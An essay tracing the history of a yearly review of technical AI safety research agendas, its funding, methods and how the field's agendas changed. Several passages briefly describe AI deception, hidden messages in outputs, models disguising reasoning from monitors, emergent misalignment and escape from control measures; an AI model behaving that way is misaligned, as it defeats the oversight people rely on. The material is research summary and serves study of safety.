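Most of the evidence is readers saying they found the review useful, which doesn't show what they did with it. Someone at MATS, which trains new alignment researchers, told Leech that the list was great for planning the programme's summer 2024 session, and also thanked him for praising MATS. Another commenter who found the review useful had been away from alignment for six months and wanted to set up a new research agenda. A reader of the next edition said they had sent several people to the first one.

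In a funding application, Leech also called the review a standard introductory resource at 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice.

Some uses of the review are documented. AE Studio, a consultancy that does alignment research on the side, linked to it when publishing its own agenda in December 2023, and again in its survey of alignment researchers two months later. Academic writers seem to have found *Understanding AI alignment research* more useful. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites the 2023 review, but this appears to be a self-citation, and the paper describes the field using the five clusters from the older study.

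Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gave the clearest reason for paying for an update. He thought such collections mainly help newcomers, by listing every area that might be worth thinking about, with key links. He saw less value in an author's opinions about which areas matter most, unless the author has excellent taste. Leech had also convinced him that the 2023 post got enough traffic to be worth keeping current. Nanda wasn't sure much had changed in a year, so he funded only the cheapest version. He expected it to contain more errors than an expensive one, but thought commenters would catch most of them.

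Nobody besides Leech seems to have connected the review with Larks. The LessWrong commenters don't mention Larks, and neither do the donors who explained on Manifund why they supported an update. One donor appreciated the "previous iterations" when there had been only one, but this could easily be a slip. The donors valued the review as a reference work.

### The 2024 edition

Leech had tried to get paid for the first review after finishing it, but failed. He offered three versions of the update. For $8,000, his team would spend 80 hours skimming everything, reuse the old headings and rely on commenters for corrections. For $13,000 they would check more details, and for $17,000 they would add academic work and a polished report for policymakers.

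The project had raised about $10,000 when Open Philanthropy recommended another $5,000. A private donor then offered to cover the difference, and Leech asked people to stop sending money. A further $10,000 arrived later, and part of it funded the 2025 edition.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* came out on 29 December 2024. Stephen McAleese, David Mathers and a writer called jordinne joined Leech and Stag for it. This time they looked well beyond LessWrong. They also collected every Alignment Forum post and went through the top 100 by score and novelty. They still decided what to include by whether it seemed relevant to them.

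They dropped Yudkowsky's five tests of trustworthiness as clutter, saying that they had made their point. In their place, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* has three new fields:

- **Problems addressed.** These come from a list by davidad of the classic difficulties in alignment, such as a superintelligence fooling its human supervisors.
- **Target case.** This is how hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to matter. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is faithful and dangerous capabilities are harder to produce than alignment. In the worst case, models seek power, deceive people without practice and hide messages in their outputs.
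- **Broad approach.** The options are engineering, studying behaviour, studying a model's internal algorithms, and mathematics or philosophy.

The target case is the most useful addition, because it partly answers readers who had wanted to know what each agenda assumes. Ordinary fine-tuning has the label "optimistic-case" and Redwood's control work has the label "worst-case", although both come under "Control the thing". Researchers have little reason to join Redwood if they think current methods will probably work, or to trust fine-tuning if they expect models to deceive their developers.

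One commenter had told the team not to do the review, because its length would mislead people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress. The team disagreed but put a warning near the top that activity is not the same as progress. The commenter had a point, because an entry with ten papers looks healthier than an entry with one, even if all ten failed to solve the problem, and a newcomer can't tell the difference from the format.

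### The 2025 edition

The third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, came out on 17 December 2025. The team spent about two hours on each entry, twice as long as the year before. Arb Research counts roughly 800 links in the 2025 edition, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023.

The team attributes the increase to a more thorough search and to growth in the field. The search probably explains most of it, because the team estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year, and two years at that rate would turn 200 links into fewer than 300.

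The team also worked more methodically. It collected more than 3,000 candidate links, had a language model filter and sort them, then went through the results by hand because the software had systematic gaps. It asked ten friends to read a draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. When a reader asked how much of the text AI had written, the team replied that its members had written the review themselves and used language models only for narrow tasks.

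The main split is now between black-box work, which deals with a model's behaviour, and white-box work, which looks inside it. This replaced the old division between understanding models and controlling them. Other top-level sections cover large laboratories, safety by construction, having AI solve the problem, theory, multi-agent systems, and evaluations. Arb Research describes the roughly 70 agendas as less "charisma-based" than before, meaning that the team groups work more by type of solution than by who leads it.

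The team stopped collecting funding figures, but the earlier ones were so poor that this is no great loss. It also published the data, the code, a spreadsheet, and a searchable website. A reader of the 2024 edition had asked for a public repository where researchers could propose changes to their own entries, and these releases come fairly close.

The 2024 and 2025 editions scored lower than the first, with 203 and 191 points, though they have had less time to collect votes.

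### Will there be a 2026 edition?

Leech has agreed on Manifund to pay for a further edition in full. *Find funding fast* names him as one of the site's regrantors, who decide where to give money that others have provided. He says plenty has happened to justify a new edition, including a return of theory and new work on legal alignment. He discloses that he ran the past editions and says neither he nor Arb will take any of the money.

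Leech admits that anyone can now get an AI to produce a version of the review. But in the team's 2025 experiments, the AI's way of dividing up the field was "extremely lacklustre", and he predicts that people will have to do much of that work by hand again. His evidence is a year old, a long time in AI, and he says it is worth checking again. He welcomes the rival maps of the field that have appeared but doesn't regard them as replacements.

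The new edition does not seem to be out as of early December 2026. The last two appeared in the second half of December, so it is not obviously late.

### Has the field turned over again?

In 2023, Leech wrote that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field, except for labels as vague as "ontology identification". He wondered whether the same would be true in 2028, but suspected that a couple of agendas would survive this time.

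The original claim was probably too strong. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives 2018 as the date of the paper that proposed AI safety via debate, and people were still working on debate in 2023, mostly under other names.

The table follows some of the 2023 entries through the next two editions. "Outputs" are the papers and posts listed for the year, and the question marks are Leech's.

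| 2023 entry | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment (30? people) | Team name in the graveyard, agenda still listed | No named successor at OpenAI |
| Anthropic's oversight of written reasoning | No public outputs | Chain-of-thought monitoring, 17 outputs |
| Ambitious mechanistic interpretability (80?) | Over 100 people, most with narrower aims | Reverse engineering, 33 outputs, and sparse coding, 44 |
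| Redwood's control evaluations (10?) | 9 people | Control, 22 outputs |
| Open Agency Architecture (5?) and provably safe systems (1??) | One shared entry, 10–50 people | Guaranteed-safe AI, 5 outputs |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (2) | 3 people | 6 outputs |
| Natural abstractions (2?) | 1–10 people | 10 outputs |

Two of the smallest agendas, Kosoy's and Wentworth's, changed least. The 2025 description of Kosoy's work is close to the 2023 one, but the funders changed, and by 2024 they included Britain's ARIA, which was paying Kosoy for related work on guaranteed-safe AI. Wentworth's project has kept its leader and gained collaborators, though its stated aim has shifted from testing whether different minds use similar concepts to building a theory of how concepts work. Such projects probably last because each depends on one committed person and a modest grant, and no company can reorganise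 them.

Other apparent changes are only changes of label. Steve Byrnes studies how the brain produces social instincts, in the hope of building something similar into AI. The review called his work "social-instinct AGI" in 2023 and "brainlike-AGI safety" in 2025. The team left him out of the 2024 edition until he pointed this out in the comments. The 2025 entry "Debate" returns to an old name, and its theory of change is the same three-part plan that the 2023 review gave for DeepMind's scalable alignment team. Davidad's plan and the separate proposal for provably safe systems merged into one entry, as Leech had hoped.

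Some work did stop. The 2024 graveyard lists the Alignment of Complex Systems group's project on how language models interact with each other. It also lists David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, but the same edition has a live entry for his group at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, so the group had moved rather than stopped.

New agendas also account for much of the change. One example is emergent misalignment, in which researchers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour and find that it starts misbehaving in many other ways. The 2025 edition lists 17 outputs for this agenda, which has no counterpart in the 2023 review.

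So far the field has mostly added new agendas to the old ones. Two years into Leech's five-year period, more than a couple of the old agendas were still active, and total turnover by 2028 looks very unlikely.

### Where the aims changed

Names and people are an incomplete guide, because researchers can keep a topic but change their aims. In the 2023 entry on written reasoning, for example, developers would penalise a model for reasoning that seems dangerous. In the 2025 entry, supervisors monitor the reasoning for signs of deception, which works only if training pressure hasn't taught the model to disguise its thoughts. Penalising bad thoughts is an obvious way to create that pressure, so part of the 2023 plan could undermine the 2025 one.

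Some work on the topic continued in 2024, although Anthropic's entry had no public outputs. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* separately lists Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal to keep a model's reasoning free of such pressure so that people could use it for oversight. OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September. Once the leading models wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, many more people had something to monitor, which probably explains the growth. The 2025 entry names researchers from several organisations, but neither of the two people named in 2023.

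Researchers stayed in interpretability but lowered their ambitions. In the 2024 edition, the team noted that most researchers working from the bottom up no longer wanted to reconstruct a network fully, only to model it well enough to root out problems such as deception. Much of the work moved to sparse coding, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that each correspond to a recognisable concept.

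*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also has an entry for "pragmatic interpretability", which uses lightweight tools on specific safety problems and explicitly gives up on complete reverse engineering. The entry has only three outputs, but it names Nanda among the people involved, and he was listed under the ambitious version in 2023.

Anthropic has now moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the company's interpretability team would focus less on fully explaining neural networks and more on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. This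 changes more than the name of the work, because Anthropic had been one of the main groups trying to explain networks fully. It doesn't show that full explanation is impossible, and 33 outputs on reverse engineering in 2025 suggest that many people were still attempting it.

Control grew from one group's project into a field, and some readers regretted it. One commenter on the 2024 edition saw the shift from alignment to control as giving up, arguing that nobody could permanently hold a being that is smarter than they are and wants to be free. Another replied that control widens the margin of safety, because good precautions might catch a model that is only just capable of escaping, and in the meantime people can use the model to speed up alignment research. They could both be right, since control could be valuable for several years and still fail against a much more capable system.

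### Superalignment and the bet on scalable oversight

OpenAI's Superalignment team ended in 2024. That May, a Bloomberg article cited by *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* reported that Jan Leike was leaving for Anthropic. He had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, who also left OpenAI.

The 2024 edition put only the team's name in the graveyard and kept an entry for automated alignment research. A reader objected that the whole team had gone, and said they had seen no new work from OpenAI on building a human-level alignment researcher. One of the review's contributors thought OpenAI's Alignment Science group was continuing something relevant, but mainly meant that the agenda was alive elsewhere, and the reader agreed. In the 2025 edition, Arb Research lists no successor to the team and no public alignment agenda for OpenAI, only one employee's personal views. Research on using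 weaker models to supervise stronger ones continues, and Leike is among the names listed under Anthropic.

This complicates Leech's claim that the big laboratories were betting everything on scalable oversight. The 2025 section on having AI solve the alignment problem lists 25 outputs, compared with about 180 for evaluations and 200 for white-box work. These totals may count some papers twice, and they cover only published work. A company could still be relying on scalable oversight for its most capable models while publishing mainly on other topics. But OpenAI, Leech's clearest example, closed the team that was pursuing scalable oversight.

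Leech had said the bet would pay off only if there were no huge jumps in capability. At the end of 2024, his team noted that OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 25%, about a year ahead of schedule. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Progress was much faster than most people expected, but the bet could still pay off, because more capable models can also be better supervisors.

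Another of Leech's predictions has held up better. He wrote that the field's real plan was to "throw together a dozen things which work in sub-AGIs and hope". His list included fine-tuning, changing a model's internal activity, careful selection of training data, restricting what a model can reach, and "dubiously scalable oversight". Most of these now have their own entries, and there are newer ones for chain-of-thought monitoring and for filters that run alongside a deployed model. The 2025 entry on activation engineering still describes the technique as another layer in a "bundle of partial alignment methods".
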